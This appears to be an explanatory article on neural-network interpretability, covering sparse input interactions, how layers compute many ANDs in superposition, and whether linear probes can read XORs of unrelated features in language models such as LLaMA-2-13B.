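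AND interactions can match any set function exactly if we use enough of them, so the small number of interactions is more informative than the close match. The fitting method favors sparsity, though. There are twice as many coefficients as masks, so many combinations fit, and the researchers choose the one with the smallest total size. They also allow each mask's output to be off by up to 2% of the average effect of removing all the chosen inputs. Still, 100 terms couldn't fit 1,024 arbitrary outputs this well, so the sparsity is a real property of the networks under these conditions.

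However, the conditions are narrow. For text, the researchers pick about ten meaningful words or phrases and leave the rest in place. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) acknowledges that a match on the selected inputs covers only the interactions among those inputs. SPEX and ProxySPEX provide more general evidence for sparsity because they cover hundreds of inputs.

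Ren, Gao and colleagues also prove that interactions must be sparse under three assumptions:

- There are no interactions above some maximum order.
- The average output rises as we keep more inputs.
- Keeping a fraction r of the inputs preserves at least r^p of the average output, for some constant p.

The bound on the number of interactions grows roughly like n^p, so the proof is useful only if p is small. In three language models, p was about 0.9 to 1.5, so keeping half of the inputs preserved at least about a third of the average output. Between 84% and 90% of the sentences met the second assumption. On average, the models had about 30 to 50 large AND interactions out of 1,024, compared with a bound of roughly 200 to 300.

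Ren, Gao and colleagues point out that parity is an exception. In a network they trained on ten-bit parity, p was between 9.9 and 19.7, so keeping half of the inputs might preserve only a thousandth of the output. They consider such tasks unusual. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) still assumes that networks have no extremely high-order interactions, because these usually represent overfitted patterns. A proof that starts from this assumption can't show whether networks learn such interactions.

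### Are high-order interactions a sign of overfitting?

Zhang, Ren and Lou tracked the interactions in an image classifier as they trained it for 256 passes through its data. At first, low-order interactions grew while medium- and high-order ones shrank. When the network began to overfit, the medium- and high-order interactions grew again.

One test of which interactions generalize compared two networks trained on different images. The networks shared over 70% of the total effect of first-order interactions but only about a third at order 6. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that the late high-order interactions appear on only a few training examples, where many of them cancel out. Networks with different weights in their early layers had these interactions on different examples,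 even when the networks were equally accurate.

We would expect networks to learn simple terms first, based on the theory of staircase functions. But whether a high-order interaction generalizes depends on the task. When a network learns three-bit parity, only the three-way interaction in its output generalizes, and any lower-order effects come from chance patterns in the training data.

Measurement error may also make high-order interactions look less general than they are. A dividend of order k adds and subtracts 2^k outputs. If the outputs have independent random errors with equal variance, the dividend's error has 2^k times that variance. At order 6, the typical error is eight times that of a single output. Two networks could therefore appear to share few sixth-order interactions partly because the estimates are noisy.

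Kang and colleagues criticize AND interactions for this reason and report that an earlier search method using them failed in practice. Fourier coefficients don't amplify errors in this way, so they recommend estimating the coefficients first and then converting them into AND interactions.

Ren, Gao and colleagues instead adjust each output by up to 4% of the total effect of the inputs, choosing the adjustments that make the interactions sparsest. This can remove random errors, but also small interactions that are real.

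### What should replace a removed input?

The results also depend on the baseline, the value that replaces a removed input. SPEX uses a mask token for text, while Zhang's group uses a fixed vector meant to carry no information. A network may never have been trained on such inputs, so its output on them may have little to do with what it learned.

The eight-neuron and four-neuron circuits for three-bit parity give identical answers on every valid input. But if we remove bits by setting them to 0, which never occurs in the data, the two circuits show completely different interactions. In the last row of the table, we instead replace each removed bit with its opposite, −1, which is a valid input for both circuits.

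| Circuit and replacement | Output with 0, 1, 2 and 3 bits kept | Dividend of each bit | Dividend of each pair | Dividend of the triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight neurons, replace with 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Four neurons, replace with 0 | 0, −1, 0, 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Either circuit, replace with −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 2 | −4 | 8 |

The Shapley values are 1/3 per bit in the first two rows and 2/3 in the last, so they hide most of these differences.

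Using valid inputs makes the two circuits agree, but it doesn't make the AND interactions sparse. For a ten-bit parity where each replaced bit is flipped, all 1,023 AND interactions are nonzero, and the largest has magnitude 1,024. The Fourier expansion of the same set function has only one term.

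## How can one layer compute many interactions at once?

A layer can compute far more interactions than it has neurons if each neuron contributes to many of them and few inputs are active (equal to 1) at the same time. The parity circuits above use all their neurons for a single interaction, whereas here the same neurons help compute thousands, and a different weighted sum of their activations gives the value of each interaction.

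### Storing three features in two neurons

This kind of sharing builds on superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons but three features, and the features have these directions, spaced 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations are the sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature, we multiply the activations by its direction, neuron by neuron, and add the results. If only feature 1 is active, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative ones into 0. If features 1 and 2 are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so a cutoff at 0.25 still identifies the active features. But if all three are active, their directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when nothing is active. As Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can distinguish these two cases.

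Features interfere with each other much less in larger layers. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so three active features disturb each reading by roughly 0.05.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many neurons a layer needs to store m features when at most s are active at once. If each feature is read as a weighted sum of the neurons, interference from the active features can add up, so the overlap between any two feature directions has to be smaller than the permitted error divided by s. Random directions achieve this with about s² log m neurons, and Garg and colleagues prove that no other choice of directions does much better. Adding a constant to each reading and applying a nonlinear function hardly reduces the number of neurons needed.

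A decoder that searches for the few features that explain the activations needs about s log(m/s) neurons, where m is the number of features and s is the number active at once. For a million features with ten active, that is about 115 neurons, compared with 1,400 for weighted sums, ignoring constants. Activations can therefore be a sum of feature directions even when no weighted sum reads the features accurately. The limit on weighted sums matters inside a network because each neuron in the next layer starts by computing one.

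Both numbers grow only logarithmically with m when s is fixed. A layer can therefore store exponentially many features, but computing new features from them is harder.

### The universal-AND task

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study a task they call universal AND, in which a layer has to compute the AND of every pair of m bits when at most s of the bits are active. The layer succeeds if, for each pair, some weighted sum of its activations plus a constant is within a small error ε of the AND.

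The task also covers XOR, because the XOR of two 0/1 bits is their sum minus twice their AND. If we can read the bits and their ANDs from a layer, we can also read every XOR.

The obvious solution uses one neuron, ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1), for each pair of inputs. With m inputs, this takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, which is 4,950 for 100 inputs and about 500 billion for a million.

Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs. The neuron counts the active inputs in its subset, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it responds only if at least two are active. To read the AND of b₁ and b₂, we average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

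For example, take 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, and let each neuron connect to each input with probability 0.1. A neuron then watches about 10 inputs and contributes to about 50 pairs, while each pair has about 10 neurons. With three active inputs, the readings for b₁ AND b₂ are:

| Active inputs | Average reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| b₁, b₂ and one other | 1.1 | 1 |
| b₁ and two others | 0.2 | 0 |
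| three others | 0.03 | 0 |

The 0.2 comes from neurons that happen to connect to one of the other active inputs. With only ten neurons per pair, this reading typically varies by about 0.13. A wider layer can use sparser connections and still have enough neurons for every pair, which reduces both the average error and the variation.

For a fixed s, Hänni and colleagues prove that about (log m)⁸/ε² neurons are enough. For large m, this grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but the eighth power makes it large at practical sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs, only 20 times smaller than the number of pairs, even before dividing by ε². For 100 inputs, it is in the millions, so the theorem guarantees no saving.

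If the inputs are in superposition, the layer must read them before combining them, and the reading errors add noise. Hänni and colleagues prove that about √m/ε² neurons are enough in this case, up to logarithmic factors.

A wide layer with random Gaussian weights also provably makes every pairwise AND readable without any training. To read the AND of two inputs, we add the activations of the neurons whose weights on those inputs have the same sign and subtract the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs. If both inputs are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other, so the first group responds more strongly on average than the second. If at most one is active, the two groups cancel on average.

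### Why the published numbers differ

Adler and Shavit (2024) study a more demanding task in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. The network must compute any chosen list of M pairwise ANDs, using different weights for each list, and keep both its inputs and outputs in superposition.

Their lower bound comes from counting the orders in which the same M ANDs can appear. There are M! orders, and each requires different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(M!) bits, or about M log M. For 4,950 ANDs, this is about 54,000 bits, so a single square matrix with one bit per weight would need at least 232 neurons. More generally, a network with a fixed number of square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight needs at least about √(M log M) neurons. With d neurons, it can compute at most about d²/log d features.

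The bound still applies if the network makes mistakes on a fixed share of the test inputs, as long as that share is under half. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the bound is weaker, and the weights need to hold only about M bits when the error rate is low enough and the list contains at most half of all possible pairs.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the bound, with about √M log M neurons. For ANDs whose inputs appear in few other ANDs, it sends both inputs to the same random set of neurons. The inputs add up to 2 there only if both are active, so subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU leaves only the AND, apart from noise that later steps remove. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found such shared sets of neurons in small trained networks by looking at the signs of the weights.

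For all pairs of m inputs, M is about m²/2, so the lower bound is at least on the order of m neurons. The √m result of Hänni and colleagues is compatible with this bound because their layer always computes the same full set of pairs, so its weights don't have to encode which pairs to compute. Their neuron count also leaves out the readouts, which have nearly 5 million weights for 1,000 neurons and 4,950 pairs. In Adler and Shavit's networks, by contrast, the outputs have to fit back into the d neurons of the next layer.

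The table leaves out constants and, in the second and third rows, logarithmic factors.

| Result | Task | Inputs | Active inputs | Permitted error | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | all pairs of m inputs | plain bits | at most s, with s fixed | ε in each reading | (log m)⁸/ε² |
| Hänni and colleagues | all pairs of m inputs | in superposition | at most s, with s fixed | ε in each reading | √m/ε² |
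| Hänni and colleagues | a deep circuit with m gates per layer | in superposition | at most s in every layer | ε, except on a negligible share of inputs | m^(2/3) · s² |
| Adler and Shavit, enough | any list of M pairs | in superposition | at most 2 | none | √M · log M |
| Adler and Shavit, necessary | any list of M pairs | any format | 2 | failure on under half of the test inputs | √(M log M) |

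Shi and colleagues note that a cutoff at 1/2 turns any reading with an error below 1/2 into an exact answer, so the difference between exact and approximate answers doesn't explain the gap between √m and the lower bound.

Removing errors matters when a network has many layers, because errors build up from one layer to the next. Hänni and colleagues insert a correction layer after each layer of ANDs, and d neurons can then simulate circuits with about d^(3/2) gates per layer. Adler and Shavit come close to d² gates per layer. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes this to applying a threshold after every stage.

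The number of dimensions needed to store the features depends on how a reliable layer is defined. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a layer that reads every pairwise AND directly from features stored in random directions, using a separate threshold unit for each pair. When s is large and m is far larger still, about 2s ln m dimensions are enough for all the answers to be right with high probability. Bringing the expected number of errors close to zero takes twice as many, because thousands of pairs share the same few noisy readings and a rare bad input therefore causes many errors at once.

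These results assume that the active inputs are random. If they are instead the ones that interfere most, the number of dimensions has to grow like s² log m, similar to the number needed to read stored features with weighted sums.

### A circuit that training found

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on universal AND with weight decay to see which circuit it would learn. The network had 100 inputs, with exactly three active in each example, and a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons followed by a linear readout for each pair of inputs. Pairs with both inputs active are rare, so the training loss gave equal total weight to pairs with zero, one and two active inputs.

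The network learned a dense circuit, in which every neuron contributes to all 4,950 readouts. Each neuron's input weights took only two values. In a typical case, about three quarters were near +0.1 and the rest near −0.25, in no apparent pattern.

For any pair of inputs, b₁ and b₂, these two values divide the neurons into four classes:

- Class A, with 9/16 of the neurons, has the positive weight on both inputs.
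- Class B1, with 3/16, has the positive weight on b₁ and the negative weight on b₂.
- Class B2, with 3/16, has the negative weight on b₁ and the positive weight on b₂.
- Class C, with 1/16, has the negative weight on both.

Suppose each neuron adds a constant of 0.05 and all other inputs are off. If only b₁ is active, a neuron in class A or B1 outputs 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. Neurons in the other two classes output 0 because their sum, −0.25 + 0.05, is negative. The table gives all four cases.

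| b₁ | b₂ | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A − B1 − B2 + C) | (20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns show AND and XOR, computed from the same neurons with different readout weights. Because the four classes respond in independent ways, other readout weights give any other function of the two bits.

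Reading XOR takes larger weights, with magnitudes that add up to 26.7 across the four classes, compared with 16 for AND and 13.3 for b₁ alone. Half of XOR's total falls on class C, which has only about 63 of the 1,000 neurons to average over. If a single bit and an XOR both fit a probe's training data, a penalty on large weights will therefore usually favor the single bit.

When three inputs are active, as in training, and the input weights are drawn at random from the two values, the AND readout averages 1.05 if b₁ and b₂ are both active and 0 otherwise. The XOR readout averages 1.31 if exactly one of them is active and 0 otherwise. Both readouts are noisiest when neither b₁ nor b₂ is active. With 1,000 neurons, the typical error in that case is 0.12 for AND and 0.31 for XOR, so XOR is readable, but much less cleanly than AND.

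### Dense or sparse?

Newgas's explanation for the dense circuit is that each readout can average over all the neurons. In the random-subset example above, a readout uses only about ten. Newgas estimates that the variance of a reading is about s²/d in the dense circuit and about s/(√d log² m) in Hänni and colleagues' construction, so the dense circuit has lower variance in wide layers with few active inputs. Weight decay also favors spreading a computation over many small weights.

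This comparison is only a rough guide to the experiment. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the formula of Hänni and colleagues connects each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs, so their construction isn't sparse at that size either. But a shortage of neurons can't fully explain the sharing, because networks with as many neurons as pairs still learned the dense circuit.

The circuit depends on sparse inputs. With ten or more active inputs, training tended to produce worse solutions, especially in layers with no more neurons than inputs. One of these solutions output 0.4 times the number of active inputs in the pair.

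The task is also easier here than inside a language model because the inputs and outputs aren't in superposition, the active inputs are random, and the readout has about 10 million weights. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, it learned a similar pattern of weights. The two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor, and Newgas doesn't expect such a pure pattern outside toy models. The experiment is better evidence that dense readouts work than that language models contain this particular circuit.

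Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found a sparser circuit on a different task in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They trained 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. This task involves no interactions, but the inputs still have to share neurons. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. With squared error, the network computed only half of the outputs.

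*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced an improvement that had seemed to show sharing under squared error, in an earlier version of this task, to training targets that unintentionally mixed the inputs. Removing the mixing eliminated the improvement. Whether and how widely a network shares neurons therefore depends on the task and the loss as well as on the number of neurons.

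### Triples and beyond

The number of possible interactions rises quickly with their order. From 100 inputs we can form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3.9 million sets of four.

Random subsets can handle interactions of order k if each neuron subtracts k − 1 instead of 1, so that it responds only when at least k of its inputs are active. But fewer neurons connect to every member of a larger set. With 1,000 neurons and a connection probability of 0.1, there are about ten neurons for each pair, one for each triple and one for every ten sets of four. To keep ten neurons per set, the layer has to be ten times wider for each additional input. Denser connections would avoid this, but they increase interference. For any fixed order, the number of neurons in Hänni and colleagues' construction still grows only as a power of log m.

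The dense circuit has a similar problem. A triple of inputs divides the neurons into eight classes, and the smallest contains about 16 of the 1,000 neurons, compared with 63 for a pair. Newgas notes that the error grows quickly with the number of inputs, so more complex circuits probably use several layers.

Adler and Shavit also use several layers, and compute the AND of k inputs as a tree of pairwise ANDs. This AND can be 1 only if at least k inputs are active, so the construction has to allow at least k active inputs. Allowing s active inputs multiplies their neuron count by about s · 2^s · log m. The factor s · 2^s is 24 for three active inputs and 10,240 for ten. They don't prove that this increase is necessary.

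In the setting of Li and colleagues, the number of dimensions needed grows more slowly, because each output has its own threshold unit and only the stored features take up dimensions. When m = s⁴, reading reliably takes about 18 s ln s dimensions for single features, 50 s ln s for pairs and 98 s ln s for triples.

Parity is harder to read than AND at every order. In 0/1 bits, the parity of three bits is

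b₁ + b₂ + b₃ − 2(b₁b₂ + b₁b₃ + b₂b₃) + 4b₁b₂b₃.

If we compute the parity of three bits from separate AND readings, an error in the three-way AND is multiplied by four. For k bits, an error in the k-way AND is multiplied by 2^(k−1), which is 512 for ten bits.

### Taking a shared layer apart

In Newgas's circuit, no neuron or small group of neurons is dedicated to a single interaction. A neuron with 75 positive and 25 negative input weights is in class A for 2,775 pairs, in class B1 or B2 for 1,875, and in class C for 300. Removing it slightly changes all 4,950 readouts, and removing any other set of neurons would also fail to delete one AND while leaving the others intact.

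Newgas points out that this is a problem for methods that explain a behavior by finding a small set of connections responsible for it. The sparser circuit of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim does have such sets. When they copied the activations for one input onto the neurons belonging to another, the largest output switched to the one for the second input in every pair they tested.

The dense circuit's outputs are easier to separate than its neurons, because each AND has its own readout direction. But 4,950 directions can't all be independent in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Erasing one direction from the activations also disturbs the readings along directions that overlap with it.

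As in the eight-neuron parity circuit, a network may not use an interaction that can be read from its activations. Hänni and colleagues show that their random layers make every pairwise AND readable, although the layers were not trained to compute ANDs. They warn that the same may be true of some features that sparse autoencoders find. To show that a network uses an interaction, researchers have to change its value in the activations and check that the network's later computation changes accordingly.

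## Do language models represent XORs of their features?

Linear probes can read XORs of unrelated features from at least some language models, even when the model has no evident reason to compute them. Sam Marks reported this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), after setting out to disprove it. This is a problem for interpretability because a strong XOR direction can make a probe fail on new kinds of data even if it does well on data like its training set.

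### AND and OR come free, XOR doesn't

Suppose a model encodes two features, a and b, along separate directions, and each feature is either 0 or 1. A linear probe can then read the sum a + b, which is 2 only if both features are on. A cutoff at 1.5 therefore gives their AND, and a cutoff at 0.5 gives their OR, even if the model computes nothing beyond a and b.

No cutoff on a weighted sum of a and b gives their XOR, as Minsky and Papert's theorem implies. The probe can get at most three of the four cases right, for example by computing OR. If all four cases are equally common, its accuracy is then at most 75%.

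A probe can read the XOR only if the activations have a further direction, beyond those for a and b. This direction doesn't have to encode the XOR itself. If it encodes the AND, for example, a probe can compute the XOR as a + b − 2(a AND b). Once a probe can read the XOR, it can also read every other function of a and b.

This argument assumes that each feature takes two distinct values. A commenter on Marks's post gave a counterexample in which two activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each feature counts as on if its activation is above 0.5. The best cutoff on the sum of the activations then gives the correct AND about 92% of the time.

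### Alice, Bob and "not"

The question came up in a dispute about contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without labels. CCS takes pairs of opposite answers to the same question and searches for a direction that gives them probabilities that sum to 1. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind added "banana" to both answers in half of the pairs and "shed" to both in the rest. CCS then sometimes learned to distinguish "banana" from "shed" instead of true from false.

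This was puzzling because both answers in a pair end in the same word. Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind researchers, explained that the probe had learned the XOR of "ends in banana" and "the answer is False". This XOR differs between the two answers in each pair, as CCS requires. The explanation works only if the model encodes the XOR along its own direction, and Marks doubted that it does.

Marks tested this on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. The data were 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", some true and some false, and 1,500 negated ones. Half began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Marks trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest. The probes' inputs were the model's layer 14 activations at the period that ends each statement.

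The activations have 5,120 dimensions and there were only about 2,400 training statements, so a probe could probably fit any labels on the training set. Accuracy on the test statements is therefore what matters, and there the XOR probes were perfect or nearly perfect. One probe predicted the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not", and it is hard to see why a model would need to represent whether exactly one of these is true.

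Marks got similar results when the names came at the end of the statements. XOR probes also worked on random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

One control tested whether the XOR probe was only using the direction for "not". Marks split the statements into those with and without "not", and subtracted each group's average activations from the activations of every statement in it. The two groups then had the same average, so a linear probe could no longer read "not" accurately. But probes could still read the XOR of "Alice" and "not", and the XOR of "not" and truth. Centering doesn't remove these XORs because it doesn't change how activations differ within each group. For example, changing "Bob" to "Alice" still moves the activations slightly differently depending on whether the statement contains "not".

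In the other control, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight arrays. This keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys what the model learned. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", since each word still has its own fixed input vector. But the probe for their XOR did no better than the 75% accuracy that an OR probe gets.

Some probes on the shuffled model scored below 50%, which made commenters suspicious. Marks attributed the low scores to how the data were split. If half of all statements about India are true and the training set happens to contain more of the true ones, the test set has more of the false ones. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth then does worse than chance. To check for this problem, Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs made from random text.

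### Why strong XOR directions would break probes

Suppose we train a probe to detect feature *a* on data where feature *b* is constant, then test it on data where *b* has the opposite value. For example, *a* could be whether a text is positive, and *b* whether it is about something other than movies.

In the ±1 coding, the XOR is the product ab. Picture a cube with axes for a, b and ab. Only four of its eight corners can occur, because a and b determine ab. If b is always +1 in training, the probe sees only two of these:

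- (1, 1, 1), where a = +1
- (−1, 1, −1), where a = −1.

The direction that best separates the two classes runs from one to the other, so it gives equal weight to a and ab. The probe's score is a + ab, which is 2 or −2 on the training data, where b is 1. When b is −1, ab equals −a, so the score is zero for both values of a. The probe's answers then depend only on random noise, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

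If the XOR direction is weaker, the cube is shorter along that axis. Let r be its length along that axis divided by its length along the a axis. The probe's score is then (1 + r²)a in training and (1 − r²)a after b flips. As long as r is below 1, the score keeps the right sign after the flip, but noise can reverse it more easily than in training. In the table, a is ±1 and the random noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

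| Strength of the XOR direction, r | Accuracy with b as in training | Accuracy after b flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.4% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 2 | nearly 100% | 0.4% |

Accuracy on familiar data rises with r, so it gives no warning of the failure.

In practice, probes often work on new kinds of data. In Marks's experiments, a truth probe trained only on "Alice:" statements also worked on "Bob:" statements. This suggests that XOR directions are usually weaker than those of the basic features. Marks found some direct evidence for this after ranking directions by how much the activations vary along them. "Not" appeared in the first direction and "Alice" in the third, but their XOR appeared only from about the sixth. One commenter doubted that this difference was large enough to explain why probes generalize.

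Weaker XOR directions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Marks pointed out that a feature b can disturb a probe for another feature a even if b never varies in the training data. Shah replied that this is a familiar kind of failure, because a is perfectly correlated with a XOR b when b is constant. Marks accepted this description but argued that the failure is much harder to fix, because no data set can vary every combination of features. With 20 features, there are more than a million XORs of two or more of them.

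### Negation is a natural test

Marks's truth probes transferred less well from unnegated statements to negated ones. Here the XOR is the truth of the whole statement, which is true if either its underlying claim is true or it contains "not", but not both. Each of these three properties is the XOR of the other two, so we can't tell from logic alone which ones a model treats as basic.

An unnegated statement is true exactly when its underlying claim is true, so a probe trained only on unnegated statements learns a mixture of the directions for statement truth and claim truth, as in the cube. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined such a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer model.

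The probe was almost perfect on unnegated statements from layer 4 on, but it got nearly everything backward on negated statements in layers 4 to 10. Its AUROC on those negated statements (the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one) was close to 0, while guessing gives 0.5. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both kinds of statement.

Poulis and colleagues also found that at layer 7, about 38% of the truth-related variance lay along the direction for the underlying claim and about 10% along the direction for the statement's actual truth. At layer 12, each direction accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the direction for actual truth dominated. In the cube, variance is proportional to r², so r was roughly 2 at layer 7 and 1 at layer 12. The table gives 0.4% accuracy for r = 2, which fits the reversed answers in the early layers.

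The experiment supports the cube argument on a newer model, but this XOR is useful to the model, so the result doesn't explain why a model would encode a useless one.

### Four explanations for useless XORs

A readable XOR requires surprisingly little. Let h(a, b) be the average activations when the features have the values a and b. The effects of the two features add up exactly only if

h(1, 1) − h(1, 0) − h(0, 1) + h(0, 0) = 0.

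If this difference isn't zero and points outside the plane of the two feature directions, it provides the extra direction that a probe needs. The probe will be accurate if the difference is large compared with the noise in that direction. The difference is the same pair term as in functional ANOVA, applied to a model's activations instead of its output. Since a network's layers are nonlinear, we should expect some difference, but it is harder to explain why it is large enough for nearly perfect accuracy.

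The simplest explanation is chance. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and after many nonlinear layers, one direction may happen to track the XOR. The shuffled model is evidence against this, because it had the same size and the same mix of weights, but the XOR could not be read from its activations.

But a test by another commenter, Fabien Roger, suggests that chance alone can make XORs readable under some conditions. Roger passed vectors of random ±1 values through ten small ReLU networks with random weights, each of which added its output to its input. The XOR of two values was readable if the input contained many copies of each value, but not if it contained only one. Features in transformers are often redundant in this way, though Roger wasn't sure they are redundant enough.

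In the wide random layers that Hänni and colleagues studied, every AND is also readable by chance, without training. The shuffled control therefore shows only that chance doesn't make the XOR readable in a network with LLaMA's shape and shuffled weights. Shuffling may have destroyed the redundancy that made the XOR readable in the trained model.

Marks gave the most weight to the explanation that many weak signals together reveal the XOR. Some ANDs are useful for a model to compute, such as "first name Michael" and "last name Jordan". A model probably has no feature for "starts with Alice and contains not", but it may have many useful features that are slightly correlated with that combination. Suppose 1,000 features each shift up or down by 0.1 standard deviations depending on the XOR. One such feature predicts the XOR with 54% accuracy. If their noise is independent, all 1,000 together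 predict it with 99.9% accuracy. Marks still found it surprising that so many features would be correlated with such an arbitrary combination.

Shah suggested that computing XORs in advance might be useful. When a, b and their XOR are all readable, later layers can read any function of a and b. The commenter Gwern added that early layers have no information about which combinations later layers will use, so it may help to compute many combinations even if most are ignored. This explanation is plausible for XORs with "not", which reverses the truth of a claim, but less so for the XOR of "true" and "banana". Shah expected some XORs to be useful and others to be accidental.

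The fourth explanation is interference. A commenter, Hoagy, proposed that a model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Suppose an attention head attends to both "Alice" and "not". Its attention weights must add to 1, so "Alice" gets less weight when the statement also contains "not". The activations for "Alice" differ with and without "not", and a probe can use that difference to read the XOR. Neurons that respond to both features would have a similar effect.

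Newgas suggests that the dense circuit for computing ANDs could explain why probes generalize even though XORs are readable, because a penalty on large weights usually favors a single bit over an XOR in that circuit. But some penalties may favor the XOR in some versions of the circuit.

### Telling the explanations apart

The weakness of XOR directions doesn't show whether they are incidental or useful to the model. Interference and weak correlations should produce weak signals, but a model may also devote less capacity to a combination that is only occasionally useful. Shah expected XORs of three or more features to be weaker still in either case.

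Gwern's version of the precomputation idea makes clearer predictions. If models compute XORs in case they are useful later, training that favors sparse activations should remove the ones that are never useful. Removing the XORs from an existing model should also make it worse at learning new tasks from examples in its prompt, whereas removing them should do little harm if they are only interference.

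Hoagy suggested testing the interference explanation by training small networks on tasks that give them no reason to compute XORs. If interference is the cause, XORs should become easier to read as more features share the same neurons. Newgas's circuit doesn't quite provide this test, because it was trained to make every AND readable, which makes every XOR readable too.

Hoagy also suggested disabling the neurons and attention heads that compute the feature *a*, then checking whether the XOR is still readable. Hoagy was less confident in this test because disabling them might also remove an XOR that the model had learned to compute, or might leave enough information about *a* to produce an accidental one.

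Smaller experiments in the discussion suggest that XORs aren't always readable. One commenter reported that in the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70m, XOR probes beat the 75% baseline only in the last layer at training step 16,000. Another tested an unnamed model on the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for the separate features were more than 90% accurate, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%. The commenter had low confidence in this result.

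### Few tests on newer models

There are few direct follow-ups. Most of the closest work from 2025 and 2026 studies truth and negation, a pair whose XOR is useful, rather than arbitrary pairs of features such as "Alice" and "not".

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, used the same kind of city statements with Llama-2-7b, a smaller model from the same family as Marks's. They compared four versions of each statement, with and without "not" and with the right or wrong country, and looked for the directions along which the versions differ most. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether the claim without "not" was true, and the third separated negated statements from unnegated ones. All three members of an XOR were therefore readable in held-out statements. They emphasize that the directions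 are orthogonal, but this isn't a finding about the model, because their method always produces orthogonal directions.

Tests of this kind need linear probes, because a quadratic probe can multiply its readings of a and b and so would find their XOR in any model that encodes both. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) compared linear and quadratic probes on Pythia models. On a task about agreement between tokens, probes that could use a single product had an AUROC 17 to 20 percentage points higher than linear probes, so the linear probes were missing much of that interaction.

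### A readable XOR may go unused

Marks counted a feature as represented if a linear probe could read it, but noted that the term usually also implies that the model uses the feature. The experiments didn't test whether the model uses the XORs, since Marks never changed an XOR in the activations to see how this affected the model's output.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the property it was trained to detect, and that later layers may never use the information it finds. Researchers can test whether the model uses this information by removing the probe's direction from the activations and measuring how the model's performance changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits this approach to Elazar and colleagues.

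*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a more detailed test on a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It breaks the probe's direction into sparse autoencoder features and ranks them both by how well they match the probe and by how strongly they affect the model's behavior. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

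Probe accuracy may be especially misleading for directions along which the activations vary little. In experiments on a small transformer, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes trained without a penalty on large weights could read a variable along directions that the network didn't use, even when the training data covered every possible input. Probes with a suitable penalty mostly found directions that did affect the network, and the activations varied a lot along these. Activations varied much less along Marks's XOR directions than along those of the basic features, so a probe's high accuracy on XORs is weak evidence that the model uses those directions.

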